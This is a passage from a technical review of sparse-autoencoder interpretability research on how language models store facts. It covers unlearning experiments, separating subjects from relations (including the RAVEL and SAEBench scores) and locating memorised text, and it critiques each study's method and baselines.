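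These results suggest that the large interpretability gap in *The Knowledge Microscope* is specific to its method. Its scores are correlations over six facts, and its neurons came from a gradient-based search, whereas Ye and colleagues sampled neurons at random and tested them on web text. Ye and colleagues did not switch anything off to see whether the model forgot a fact, so their results do not contradict the larger effect of features on answers.

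A trained dictionary may also contain features that the network does not have. For 66 per cent of the transcoder's features, no neuron wrote in even a loosely similar direction (a cosine of 0.3 or more). Ye and colleagues could not tell whether the transcoder had split mixed neurons into cleaner parts or invented some of its features.

The gradient-based search is itself a doubtful way to find neurons that store facts. It comes from Dai and colleagues' work on knowledge neurons, and it estimates how much the answer's probability changes as a neuron rises from a baseline to its actual value. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applied Dai and colleagues' version to one layer and 20 prompts with answers as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter". Eight neurons were among the top 20 on at least 16 of the prompts. This overlap is hard to reconcile with each fact having its own neurons. Zeroing the top 20 raised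 the answer's probability, rather than lowering it, by 8 percentage points on average.

Chen and colleagues used a later variant of the search, and removing the neurons it found lowered the answer's probability. But features that outperform neurons chosen this way might not outperform the best possible choice of neurons.

### Early attempts at unlearning

Unlearning means removing chosen knowledge from a trained model while preserving the rest. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried this with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which it would be very unlikely to do by guessing. This left 172 of 1,273 questions for the chat version of Gemma 2B.

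One feature in layer 9 fires on text about natural selection and adaptation. Farrell and colleagues tested it on a question about why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. When they set the feature to zero, the model still gave the right answer a probability above 0.99. Setting it to −5 changed little, and the model became almost certain of a wrong answer only at about −20. A feature's activation is never negative on ordinary text, and the highest value they observed for this one was 10.88. The feature can control the answer, in Che and Li's sense, but the model does not seem to depend on the feature's natural value.

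This contrasts with the ΔProb of 0.6 from zeroing a single feature in *The Knowledge Microscope*. Among other differences between the experiments, Farrell and colleagues chose a feature for its topic instead of its strength, and their model only had to pick a letter. Still, we would expect this contrast if the most active features on ParaRel prompts often do something more general than represent the topic, or if rebuilding caused much of the drop.

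Farrell and colleagues made Gemma 2 2B fail a substantial share of the biology questions by setting 10 to 20 features to negative values. They compared this with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which retrains a model so that unwanted text pushes its hidden states in a random direction. For a similar amount of forgetting, the SAE method damaged answers about history, geography and other unrelated subjects more than RMU did, although it appeared to raise the prediction loss on web text less.

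The researchers also tested whether the features' directions mattered. Whenever a biology feature fired, they set a random feature to a large negative value instead of the biology feature. Gemma 2 2B then forgot much less, so the original directions mattered in that model. In Gemma 2B, random directions worked just as well, so the biology features may have served only to detect biology questions, after which any large disturbance would spoil the answer.

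### Editing the weights

Farrell and colleagues changed only activations and left the knowledge in the weights. Chen and colleagues wanted a permanent edit and devised a method called FeatureEdit in their preprint and FeatureErase in the conference version. To test it, they invented 1,500 phone numbers, home addresses and email addresses, wrote six questions or incomplete sentences for each, and fine-tuned the Gemma models on them.

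The method starts from the features that are active on a private fact. For each one, it calculates

h = W_encᵀ p

where p is a list with a 1 for the chosen feature and 0 for every other. The result is simply the feature's encoder direction, with one number for each MLP neuron. Any neuron whose number is above 0.1 or below −0.1 counts as involved. With four neurons and h = (0.6, 0.05, −0.3, 0.02), these are the first and third. The method then zeroes weights through which the involved neurons write to the hidden state.

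Chen and colleagues describe h as the feature's contribution to the MLP activations, but that would be its decoder direction. The encoder direction only shows which neurons make the feature fire. In its last step, FeatureErase is supposed to zero only some of a neuron's output weights, whereas the neuron-based method zeroes all of them. This step is also unclear, because its formula identifies the row of the weight matrix by the feature's number, and there are far more features than rows.

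FeatureErase nevertheless scored much better than the neuron method. Models edited with FeatureErase failed to answer the private questions about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the neuron method. When the questions were rephrased, they failed about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent. They answered unrelated questions correctly about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent. FeatureErase also changed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, about a third as much as the neuron method did.

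The neuron method is a weak baseline, since it left the models unable to answer most unrelated questions. The private facts chosen are also easy to make a model forget. Each invented phone number contains seven random digits, so an edit that reduced the model's accuracy to 80 per cent per digit would leave it getting the whole number right only 21 per cent of the time (0.8⁷). General damage of this kind could look like erasure while sparing one-word facts. Other people's phone numbers, which the researchers did not try to erase, would be a better control.

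In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) use features to edit weights. They pass each neuron's output vector through an SAE trained on MLP outputs. If the vector strongly activates a feature for an unwanted concept, such as Harry Potter, they set that feature to a negative value, rebuild the vector and store it in the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the erased concepts fell to 7.7 per cent of its original level, while accuracy on similar topics stayed at 87.6 per cent. For Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 14.3 and 84.1 per cent.

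This is better evidence that SAE features can pick out knowledge in the weights, because the test of similar topics is demanding. For Harry Potter, it includes questions about *The Lord of the Rings*. However, the method erases broad concepts, and it worked best for those with precise features in the dictionary, such as golf and baseball, and less well for uranium. General knowledge suffered more when a concept had many features, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues attribute to accumulated reconstruction error.

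Another way to make a permanent change is to train the model itself to suppress features that are more active on unwanted text than on text it should retain, as *CRISP* (2025) does. Whatever the editing method, suppressed behaviour can return.

### Erasing one person among many

Removing one person's details is closer to removing a single fact than removing all knowledge of a topic is. Researchers often test this with TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. They fine-tune a model on all the authors, then try to erase some and keep the rest. The entries share a format and much of their vocabulary, so a feature for "questions about writers" can't separate the authors to erase from those to keep.

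*Neuralyzing the Trace* (Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji, 2026) found that ordinary SAE features are poor tools for erasing knowledge of one author while keeping knowledge of others. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, even the five most selective features for an author were on average only about 1.9 times as active on that author as on other text. Removing such features damaged knowledge of the other authors almost as much as knowledge of the target author. Replacing the hidden state with the SAE's reconstruction also harmed the knowledge they wanted to keep, even before any features were removed. ΔProb does not separate out this damage.

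They trace the poor selectivity to the training loss. Under simplifying assumptions, the reconstruction error is

L = Σ Eⱼ(1 − Cⱼ)

where Eⱼ is the average squared length of the part of the hidden state that represents concept j, and Cⱼ is the fraction of it that the SAE captures. In one layer of Qwen, the three main directions of the background text had about 329 times as much of this "energy" as the three main directions left for the erased authors once the background was removed. At that ratio, capturing another 1 per cent of the background lowers the loss more than three times as much as capturing everything specific to the authors. An SAE therefore has little incentive to learn a feature for one author, even if the model can answer questions about that author perfectly.

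Zehavi and colleagues propose SCALPEL, which trains the dictionary for this goal. They rewrite each author's facts in many ways and add a loss term that rewards the SAE for using similar features on different versions of the same author's facts, and different features on text to be kept. The five most selective features were on average 24.5 times as active on their author as on other text. Subtracting such features gave results competitive with RMU without changing the model's weights. But an SAE trained with labelled examples of what to forget gives less evidence of how the model would otherwise divide up its knowledge.

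A larger dictionary may also help. Chen and colleagues had suggested that size matters little, because features active on facts had similar positions in dictionaries of different sizes. A feature's position in a dictionary is normally arbitrary, so this is hard to interpret. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, tested size directly on TOFU. They suppressed between 50 and 500 features that were more active on the author to be erased than on the others, and measured

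selectivity = rise in loss on the erased author / rise in loss on the others

Increasing the dictionary size from 4,000 to 64,000 features raised selectivity from 3.1 to 6.1 in Llama 3.2 1B and from 1.1 to 5.5 in GPT-2 Large, but lowered it slightly in GPT-2 Small, from 2.3 to 2.0. Hatua and colleagues think larger dictionaries help when they separate the erased author's features from those of other authors. In the larger models, the erased author and the others shared fewer active features as dictionaries grew, though the decline was uneven in Llama.

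Better reconstruction could also produce part of the gain, because Hatua and colleagues ran the edited model on the SAE's output and compared it with the original model, so their measure includes reconstruction error. Suppose that suppressing features raises the loss by 0.6 on the erased author and 0.1 on the others, a selectivity of 6. If reconstruction error adds 0.5 to both, the measured selectivity is 1.1/0.6, or about 1.8. A larger dictionary would therefore score higher even if it only rebuilt hidden states more accurately. The smallest dictionary in GPT-2 Large had a selectivity of 1.1, meaning almost equal damage to both groups, which fits this explanation.

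### Making a known name look unknown

*Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yamashita, Ito and colleagues, 2025) bases an unlearning method on the known-name and unknown-name features. The method retrains the model to make its hidden state for a person's name resemble its hidden state for an unknown name, rather than looking for features that hold the person's details.

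They selected features by separation score, as Ferrando and colleagues had, but kept every feature with a score above 0.4 in either direction. At the last token of the name, training reduces the loss

L = Σ_known max(z + 1, 0) + Σ_unknown max(1 − z, 0)

where z is a feature's pre-activation. A known-name feature with z = 3 adds 4 to the loss and stops adding to it once z falls to −1. An unknown-name feature with z = −0.5 adds 1.5, until z reaches 1. Each training step applies this loss in one randomly chosen layer, because training all layers at once was unstable.

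Yamashita and colleagues tested the method on 100 real people, stopping before accuracy on other knowledge fell by more than 10 per cent. Accuracy on questions about the erased people fell from 81.1 to 46.8 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 80.1 to 57.1 per cent in Gemma 2 9B. On related knowledge that the models were meant to keep, accuracy fell by 0.4 points in Llama and 1.5 points in Gemma. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell by just over 3 points in each model.

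Yamashita and colleagues also applied RMU, which pushes the hidden state in a random direction, to the same token. This lowered Llama's accuracy to 56.9 per cent. The drop was about 70 per cent as large as the one from their own method, so much of the effect in Llama may come from disturbing the name's hidden state in any way at all. In Gemma, RMU lowered accuracy only to 75.1 per cent, so the choice of features seems to matter more there. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the contribution of the recognition features, because the two methods also differ in their losses and training.

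The method changes whether the name seems familiar, and it also removes much of the readable information about the person from the name's hidden state. In a separate experiment on 20 people, Yamashita and colleagues trained models for up to 200 passes, stopping earlier if the model gave no correct answers about the person. They then repeated Geva and colleagues' check on the name's hidden state, counting how many of its top 50 vocabulary tokens related to the person. In Llama, training that simply makes the correct text less likely left this share almost unchanged, whereas their method lowered it substantially in the middle and later layers.

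This helps reconcile the results with Che and Li's finding that copying natural values of a single recognition feature barely changes abstention in Gemma 2 2B. Yamashita and colleagues changed many features across all layers, pushed them to chosen targets and let training alter the weights. The model may have lost the answers because the attributes were missing, while the recognition features served mainly as a training target that moved its hidden state towards the one it has for an unknown person.

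## Separating a place from the fact asked about it

To complete "Paris is in the country of", a model has to combine a subject (Paris) with a relation (the country a city is in). If separate features represent the subject and the relation, a researcher should be able to change one without changing the other. A harder test is whether some of the features for Paris represent its country and others its continent. SAE features do well on the first test but only moderately on the second.

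### Grouping features that fire together

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, looked for subject and relation features in Gemma 2 2B. They asked the model for the capital, currency and language of ten countries. Each prompt gave three examples, such as "The capital city of Peru is Lima", followed by an unfinished sentence about the country being tested.

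For each prompt, they took the five most active Gemma Scope features at every token in every layer. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens correlated above 0.9. They then dropped features that fire on more than 1 per cent of ordinary tokens and called each remaining set of linked features a component.

Only a few components had much effect when ablated. Deng and colleagues used the changes in the model's predictions to pick one component for each country and one for each relation. The final China component contains only the features that appeared for all three questions about China, and the final capital component contains only those that appeared for every country. Searching Neuronpedia's labels would not have worked, because none of the components from prompts about Spain had a label that mentioned Spain.

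This method groups features by where they fire. If "China" occurs once in a prompt, any two features that fire only at that token have a correlation of 1, whatever they represent. The method could therefore put a feature for China's currency and one for its language in the same component. It can separate China from "capital", but it isn't designed to separate different facts about China.

Eight of the ten country components begin in the first layer. China's spans almost the whole network, while Nigeria's is concentrated in the early and middle layers. The relation components lie in the last quarter to half of the network. This is later than we might expect, because Geva and colleagues found that information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject does. The late components may represent the kind of answer the model should give, such as a currency, more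 than the wording of the question.

### Swapping the country, the relation or both

To change an answer, Deng and colleagues ablated the component for the country or relation in the prompt and amplified another. They amplified a component by raising each of its features by a fixed fraction of the highest activation they had recorded for that feature. For this they used new prompts that asked a direct question and gave no examples. The table shows their ablation and steering results for China.

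| Question | Ablated | Amplified | Most probable next tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's capital | Nothing | Nothing | Beijing 97% |
| China's capital | China | Nothing | Madrid 39%, Warsaw 10%, Rome 9.5% |
| China's capital | Capital | Nothing | "the" 12%, China 6.7%, Beijing 6.4% |
| China's language | China | Nigeria | English 71%, Yoruba 5.6% |
| China's language | Language | Capital | Beijing 96% |
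| China's currency | China and currency | Nigeria and capital | Abuja 70%, Lagos 25% |
| China's currency | China and currency | Nigeria and language | English 96% |

Without the China component, the model still produces the name of a capital, but one no longer tied to China. If the capital component is removed instead, the model still produces words connected with China but mostly stops naming the capital. Replacing both components made the model answer a question about China's currency with the capital of Nigeria.

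General damage to the model could hardly produce such specific answers. Deng and colleagues tried every swap among the ten countries and three relations. They then repeated the experiment on translating English words into Spanish, French or German, and on transforming verbs, for example into the past tense or a synonym.

| Task | New subject, same relation | Same subject, new relation | Both new |
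|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The country results cover 270 swaps of the country, 60 of the relation and 540 of both. Swapping verb relations worked much less well and never produced a synonym, an antonym or a past tense. Deng and colleagues suggest that these relations are too broad for a component that promotes a particular kind of word, and that attention heads may handle them instead. The division into subject and relation components is well supported for facts about countries but may not extend to every relation.

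The country results may also look somewhat better than they should, because the researchers chose the components by hand and, in the first version of the paper, picked the steering strengths that gave the highest success rates. But those strengths were modest, at 10 per cent of the recorded maximum for countries and 45 per cent for relations. By contrast, when names were steered in Gemma 2, the added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state.

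Deng and colleagues also steered with only the most influential feature of each component. The success rates for country facts fell to 83 per cent for changing either the country or the relation, and 75 per cent for changing both. The rest of the component therefore helps, but a single feature can usually switch the model's answers about capital, currency and language to another country. Such a feature identifies the country rather than any one of the three facts.

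### Changing one fact and leaving the others

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. It covers five types of entity, including 3,552 cities with a country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. Suppose a researcher has found a set of features, F, for a city's country. The researcher runs the model on a sentence about Tokyo, records the values of F at the entity token, and patches them into prompts about Paris. The model should now say that Paris is in Japan but still place it in Europe.

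Write y(x, F ← x′) for the model's answer to prompt x after the researcher has patched F with its values from prompt x′. Let E be the city in x, E′ the city in x′, and A_E the value of attribute A for city E. For a target attribute A, the scores are

Cause = average of [y(x_A, F ← x′) = A_E′]

Isolation = average over the other attributes B of [y(x_B, F ← x′) = B_E]

Disentanglement = (Cause + Isolation) / 2

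Each bracket is 1 if its equation holds and 0 otherwise, and x_A is a prompt that asks about A. If patching changes the country on 80 of 100 prompts and preserves the continent on 60 of 100, cause is 0.8, isolation is 0.6 and disentanglement is 0.7. Huang and colleagues use only prompts that the model answers correctly without patching.

Only the part of the average above 0.5 is evidence of separation. A method that does nothing scores at least 0.5, because it leaves the other attributes unchanged. Its isolation score is therefore 1, even though its cause score is close to 0. Replacing all of the model's information about Paris with its information about Tokyo would also score about 0.5, with a cause score close to 1 and an isolation score close to 0.

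In Llama 2 7B, SAE features scored 0.486 on entities not used to find them, which is slightly worse than doing nothing. The best method, a multi-task version of distributed alignment search (DAS), scored 0.601. DAS is a supervised method that uses the desired answers to learn a rotation of the hidden state, so that patching a few of the new axes changes the target attribute. The multi-task version is also trained so that patching those axes leaves the other attributes unchanged.

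This was a weak test of SAEs because Huang and colleagues trained their own SAE on only 100,000 sentences for each type of entity, and chose its features with a probe that predicts the attribute rather than by testing what the features do. The DAS result is more informative about the model. All five supervised methods had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude, although language and continent were separable.

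Some of this may reflect how the model infers one fact from another. A model that infers the continent from the country should answer "Asia" after an intervention changes Paris's country to Japan, but RAVEL counts that as a failure of isolation. Isolation also depends on the layer. For the country features that multi-task DAS found, it rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. A supervised method's score on the same model and layer gives a rough idea of how much separation is possible there, so an SAE's score should be compared with it.

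### Forty cities in GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, made this comparison for countries and continents. They used 40 cities with single-token names whose country and continent GPT-2 small knew. For each SAE, they trained a mask to choose which features to patch:

f_new = (1 − w) f_first + w f_second

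Here f_first and f_second are a feature's values for the two cities, and w is a learned weight for that feature. Training gradually pushes every w to 0 or 1, so the final mask either keeps a feature's original value or replaces it.

Chaudhary and Geiger tested four public SAEs: OpenAI's TopK SAE, a standard SAE by Joseph Bloom, and two that Apollo Research trained partly to preserve the model's output. The baseline applies the same kind of mask to the plain coordinates of the hidden state, which they call neurons. DAS is the upper bound. These are the results for layer 1 when the target is the country.

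| What they patched | Country changes | Continent stays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS axes | 94% | 93% | 94% |
| OpenAI SAE features | 95% | 51% | 73% |
| Plain coordinates | 96% | 46% | 71% |
| Apollo SAE features, second version | 86% | 33% | 59% |
| Apollo SAE features, first version | 84% | 24% | 54% |
| Bloom SAE features | 49% | 36% | 43% |

Only the OpenAI SAE matched the baseline. In layer 5, it scored 70 per cent against 73 for the plain coordinates and 94 for DAS.

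Even the baseline may involve very little separation. Its mask patched 89 per cent of the coordinates, nearly the whole state, to change the country. It patched 12 per cent to change the continent while preserving the country, and the continent came out as intended only 48 per cent of the time. Replacing the whole state would preserve the continent whenever the two cities share one. If slightly under half of the pairs do, this would score about 71 per cent without any separation, and the OpenAI SAE is hardly better than that.

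Reconstruction error also lowers the SAEs' scores. In layer 5, GPT-2 kept 88 per cent of its knowledge of the cities when it ran on states reconstructed by the OpenAI SAE. Patching the SAE's features changed the country in 88 per cent of cases, compared with 97 per cent for the baseline, which involves no reconstruction. The SAE preserved the continent slightly more often than the baseline did (53 against 49 per cent), so its lower average probably comes from reconstruction error rather than from more entangled features.

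The upper bound is probably too high. The same 40 cities appear in training and testing, though in different pairs, and a hidden state in GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates, so a learned rotation could easily fit those cities without finding a general direction for "country". This doesn't excuse the SAEs' lower scores, since their masks were trained on the same cities, but the true gap may be smaller than 20 points.

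### Scores for newer SAEs

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included RAVEL among the eight SAE tests in *SAEBench*, which they ran mainly on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Their version covers the country, continent and language of cities, and the birth country, field and gender of Nobel laureates. They train a mask on 7,000 examples, rewarding it for changing the target attribute in half of them and for preserving the other attributes in the rest. A supervised combination of DAS and a mask scored 0.87.

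Among the SAEs Karvonen and colleagues trained, Matryoshka SAEs did best at the usual levels of sparsity. Scores generally rose with the number of active features and were highest with more than 400 per token. They suspect that an SAE forced to use few features packs several concepts into each. If so, greater sparsity makes a feature list easier to read but also makes it harder to change one fact without changing others.

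Two papers report the most recent scores for the same layer. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 features. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, compared dictionaries of 524,000 features.

| SAE | Source | Cause | Isolation | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
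| Gemma Scope, 65,000 features | Chanin | 0.676 | 0.736 | 0.706 |
| BatchTopK, 524,000 features | Vafaii and colleagues | 0.719 | 0.776 | 0.748 |
| Gemma Scope, 524,000 features | Vafaii and colleagues | Not given | Not given | 0.756 |
| BeFOND, 524,000 features | Vafaii and colleagues | 0.800 | 0.854 | 0.827 |

The isolation score in the first row follows from the other two. BatchTopK is a form of TopK that limits the number of active features across a batch of tokens instead of for each token.

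BeFOND, Vafaii and colleagues' method, finds the active features in repeated steps instead of using an encoder. During these steps, features that point in similar directions suppress one another. If a feature for France already accounts for part of the hidden state, an overlapping feature activates less strongly for that part. BeFOND also learns its dictionary in a way that helps rare features. It needed 1/160 as much training text as the Gemma Scope SAE of the same size, but it takes more computation per token. Because its score is close to the supervised 0.87, much of the mixing in earlier SAEs may come from the SAEs rather than the model.

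The improvement is too large to be measurement noise. When Chanin repeated the test on one SAE with different random seeds, the disentanglement score had a standard deviation of only 0.001, though the cause score was much noisier. The main concern is that the mask is trained on the desired answers and can choose among many thousands of features, so a good score may reflect the mask's choices more than the quality of the features.

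Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) give a strong reason for this concern in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs whose encoder or decoder directions stayed at, or close to, random starting values. These scored 0.73 on RAVEL, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. A score in the low 0.7s is therefore no evidence that an SAE has learned separate features for country and continent. BeFOND scores well above that level, but it would be fairer to compare it with a version of BeFOND that has random directions.

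*C²R* (2026) tested a possible cause of the mixing of attributes with a training method that reduces feature splitting and absorption, in which one feature represents part of what another should. The RAVEL score stayed about the same, so either these faults contribute little to the mixing or the mask can compensate for them by selecting several features.

SAEs did less well in a separate benchmark, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), which compared methods for locating the variables a model computes with, partly using RAVEL's cities. DAS did best, and SAE features were no better than the hidden state's plain coordinates. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) later beat the unsupervised methods on the same city task by dividing the space of hidden states into regions, each with its own centre and local directions. It also beat DAS at changing the continent. Patching only the centres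 worked about as well as the whole method, so the model may represent a city's continent partly by which region the hidden state lies in. An SAE describes every state as a sum of directions, so it may be poorly suited to finding this kind of representation.

### Why whole answers can move while attributes stay mixed

Deng and colleagues' success rates and the RAVEL scores measure different things. Replacing China with Nigeria should change the capital, currency and language together, so a component that mixes all three can produce the right result. The same applies to Lindsey and colleagues' replacement of Texas with California in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

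We can see the difference by applying RAVEL's formula to the country swaps as if they were meant to change only the capital. The capital changed in 98 per cent of cases, so cause would be 0.98. But the currency and language also changed to those of the new country in 93 and 96 per cent of cases, so isolation could hardly be much above 0.1, even allowing for countries that share a currency or language. Disentanglement would be about 0.55 at most, only slightly above the 0.5 for changing nothing.

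A small example shows how features can allow the first kind of change and prevent the second. Suppose a hidden state has one coordinate for country and one for continent, but the SAE has learned the diagonal directions f₁ = (1, 1) and f₂ = (1, −1). Paris is at (3, 1), which is 2f₁ + f₂, and Tokyo is at (5, 3), which is 4f₁ + f₂. Patching f₁, with or without f₂, turns Paris into Tokyo, while patching only f₂ changes nothing. Moving Paris to Japan but keeping it in Europe would require the state (5, 1), or 3f₁ + 2f₂, which no choice of patched features can produce. DAS could rotate the axes back and patch the country coordinate alone.

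The layout of the prompt and the network also makes it easier to separate subject from relation. The country's name appears at one token and the model produces the answer at another, and the relation components are mostly in later layers. The country and continent of Paris, by contrast, accumulate in the same hidden state. RAVEL tests that one state, usually in one layer, whereas Deng and colleagues changed features across many layers.

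Their check for side effects does not settle the question either, because it left out questions that overlapped with the ablated country and relation. The model answered all the remaining country questions correctly with components for country facts ablated. A more direct test would be to divide the Nigeria component into parts and look for one that changes the answer about China's capital to Abuja while the model still says that people in China speak Chinese.

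## Features tied to memorised passages

Studies of memorisation compare passages that a model reproduces word for word with passages that it doesn't. A memorised passage has no attribute to swap, so researchers can't test it the way they test factual recall, by changing the country in a question and checking whether the capital changes. Two SAE studies from 2025 made their models produce less memorised material, but neither isolated a feature for memorisation. One steered with random features, and the other compared two sets of code that could differ in ways other than whether the model had trained on them.

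### Earlier searches for the location of memorised text

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, studied GPT-Neo 125M, an open model with 12 layers. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of 13,450 paragraphs from its training data. It reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 442 paragraphs. The researchers compared these with 12,422 paragraphs for which the model got at most ten tokens right before its first mistake.

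Researchers calculated the gradient for every weight, which measures how much a small change in that weight would affect the prediction loss on a paragraph. Memorised paragraphs had smaller gradients overall, but with more of the gradient in the lower layers. Many components were involved, but head 2 in layer 1, which attends mainly to rare words, stood out. A single rare word can determine whether the model recalls a passage. In one paragraph, replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the opening, shortened the model's exact continuation by 45 tokens.

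Stoehr and colleagues then fine-tuned only the 0.1 per cent of weights with the largest gradients, aiming to disrupt the memorised paragraphs and preserve the others. This worked better than fine-tuning all the weights, while fine-tuning a random 0.1 per cent failed. The gradients are evidently useful for choosing which weights to edit, but, as with facts, those weights may not be where the model stores the text. Many of the memorised paragraphs they print are subscription notices, trademark statements and web-page code, so part of the gradient pattern may reflect the kind of text rather than memorisation.

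Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by comparing two copies of the same Pythia checkpoint. They continued training both on the same data, except for a set of new passages inserted into the data for only one copy. Almost any difference in how the two copies handle those passages must come from training on them.

The control copy also correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens in the memorised passages, so predicting these did not require memorisation. To see what the other tokens depend on, the researchers replaced hidden states in the opening of a passage with states from random text. In the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, "thank" depends on the opening, but the next word, "you", does not. Dependence on the opening fell as the passage went on.

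Huang and colleagues then patched hidden states from the copy that had memorised the passages into the control copy. At the last layer, this made the control produce the next memorised token 85 per cent of the time, but patches almost never produced the next four. In most layers, more than half of the effect on the next token remained when the control's own attention or MLP block did that layer's computation, even though the block had never trained on the passage. In a few low layers, only about 30 per cent remained, so those layers probably store some of the memorised information. This agrees with the gradient results, but Huang and colleagues conclude that memorisation mostly uses the model's general language abilities and is therefore very hard to isolate.

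They also tested three methods for removing memorised paragraphs from GPT-Neo 125M. The table shows how many of the 50 tokens the model still reproduced on average from the original opening, from longer or shorter openings, and from openings with a word replaced by a similar one.

| Removal method | Original opening | Longer or shorter | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
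| Fine-tuning a few weights | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Removing neurons | 4 | 14 | 11 |

Some of the increase comes from the scoring, because each figure for altered prompts is the best result from many variants of the opening. The increase still shows that the models had kept text they no longer produced from the original prompt. Studies that suppress a "memorisation feature" should include the same test.

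*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports that when noise disturbs the early layers, later layers largely restore the hidden states but not the exact passage, and interprets this as a sign of specific components for memorisation. However, exact reproduction is fragile, and a small amount of general damage could have the same effect. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) found that circuits that start a memorised passage can also continue it, but circuits that only continue it cannot start it. If this is right, there may be no single feature for memorisation, and a feature that matters at the first memorised token may not matter at the tenth.

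### A neuron that detects memorised text

Memorisation may be easy to detect even if it is hard to isolate. For *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, Slonski (2024) collected 100 texts that Pythia 1B had memorised, including speeches, Bible passages, licences and nursery rhymes, and paired each with a text of similar style that the model had not memorised, such as another speech of similar length. This gave 10,000 tokens, half of them memorised. Slonski ranked neurons by Cohen's d, the difference between a neuron's average activations on memorised and unmemorised tokens divided by the pooled standard deviation. The best neuron in the tenth layer's MLP classified 99 per cent of the tokens correctly.

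Because of the matching, neither topic nor style can easily explain this result. The model's confidence might, because Slonski identified memorised texts by the model's very high confidence in the right tokens. To guard against this, Slonski added repeated text, recalled facts and simple patterns, which a model also predicts confidently, and labelled them as not memorised. A separate coordinate of the hidden state seems to track confidence. At layer 13, its value correlates at about −0.7 with the probability of the model's top prediction.

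Fame is harder to rule out as an explanation. The memorised texts include the Gettysburg Address, and the texts paired with them are presumably less well known. A neuron that fires on very famous text would separate the two sets even if it played no part in reproducing the words.

Slonski used another neuron from the same layer to label two million tokens of ordinary text, then trained probes on the labels. Their accuracy of 99.9 per cent mostly shows that a probe can reproduce the neuron's labels, though they also did nearly as well on matched texts. The sequences that the probe classified as memorised but the model predicted badly are more informative. Slonski read 1,000 of them and found that 79 per cent were largely memorised, often templates with a few details changed. The probe also responds to some formulaic text that Slonski does not consider truly memorised. Another 18 per cent of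 the sequences were disclaimers and calls to action, such as "Click here to".

The probe's score also depends on nearby text. When five memorised speeches came before an unmemorised one, the score in layer 9 rose from 0.2 to 52 out of 100 over the first 20 tokens, but the model's predictions hardly changed. The score can therefore be fairly high when the model is not reproducing memorised text.

Subtracting the probe's direction from the hidden states raised the loss on memorised texts to about the level of unmemorised ones and barely changed the loss on the unmemorised texts. A search algorithm had chosen how strongly to subtract the direction in order to produce this result, so the experiment is evidence of what Che and Li call control, but not of what they call use.

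### Steering with random features

Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025), in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, asked whether particular SAE features matter for memorised text or whether any steering would reduce it. Each prompt named one of 40 well-known books, such as *Pride and Prejudice* or *The Hobbit*, and asked the chat version of Gemma 2 9B for the book's first few lines.

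This test differs from the usual test of memorisation because the model receives a book's title instead of the start of the passage, so it has to recall the opening from the title, much as it would recall the author. The researchers scored each answer by finding the longest sequence it shares with the real opening, in the same order but allowing gaps, and dividing that sequence's length by the length of the opening. A loose paraphrase can therefore score well above zero, and a refusal to quote a copyrighted book would look like successful suppression.

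Each of the 100 experiments used a random layer (9, 20 or 31), a random feature from that layer's 131,072, and a random strength between −100 and 100. The strength multiplies the feature's largest observed activation so, taken literally, a strength of 50 means adding the feature at fifty times its maximum. Some answers at about that strength were fluent, so the amount actually added was probably smaller, but it is unclear by how much.

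In all three layers, the overlap with the real openings fell markedly once the steering strength passed 50 in either direction, and no single feature stood out. Suri and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently strong disturbance reduces memorised output. Their examples support this. Steering with a feature for San Francisco replaced the opening of the first Harry Potter book with a foggy morning in that city, and a feature for cats made the model discuss the word "meow". With a feature for rhymes suppressed, the model kept Mr Dursley's name and his address at number four, Privet Drive, but lost the original wording and wrote that he "treated his family like animals".

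The experiment tested too few features to show that specific features don't matter. If each of the three dictionaries contained 100 features for memorised text, 100 random draws would have about a 7 per cent chance of including any of them. A proper test would choose candidate features first and compare them with random ones at the same strength. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) has a suitable control, although it studies how a model corrects itself when steered off topic. It compares switching off 26 chosen SAE features with switching off random features that fire about as often and as strongly.

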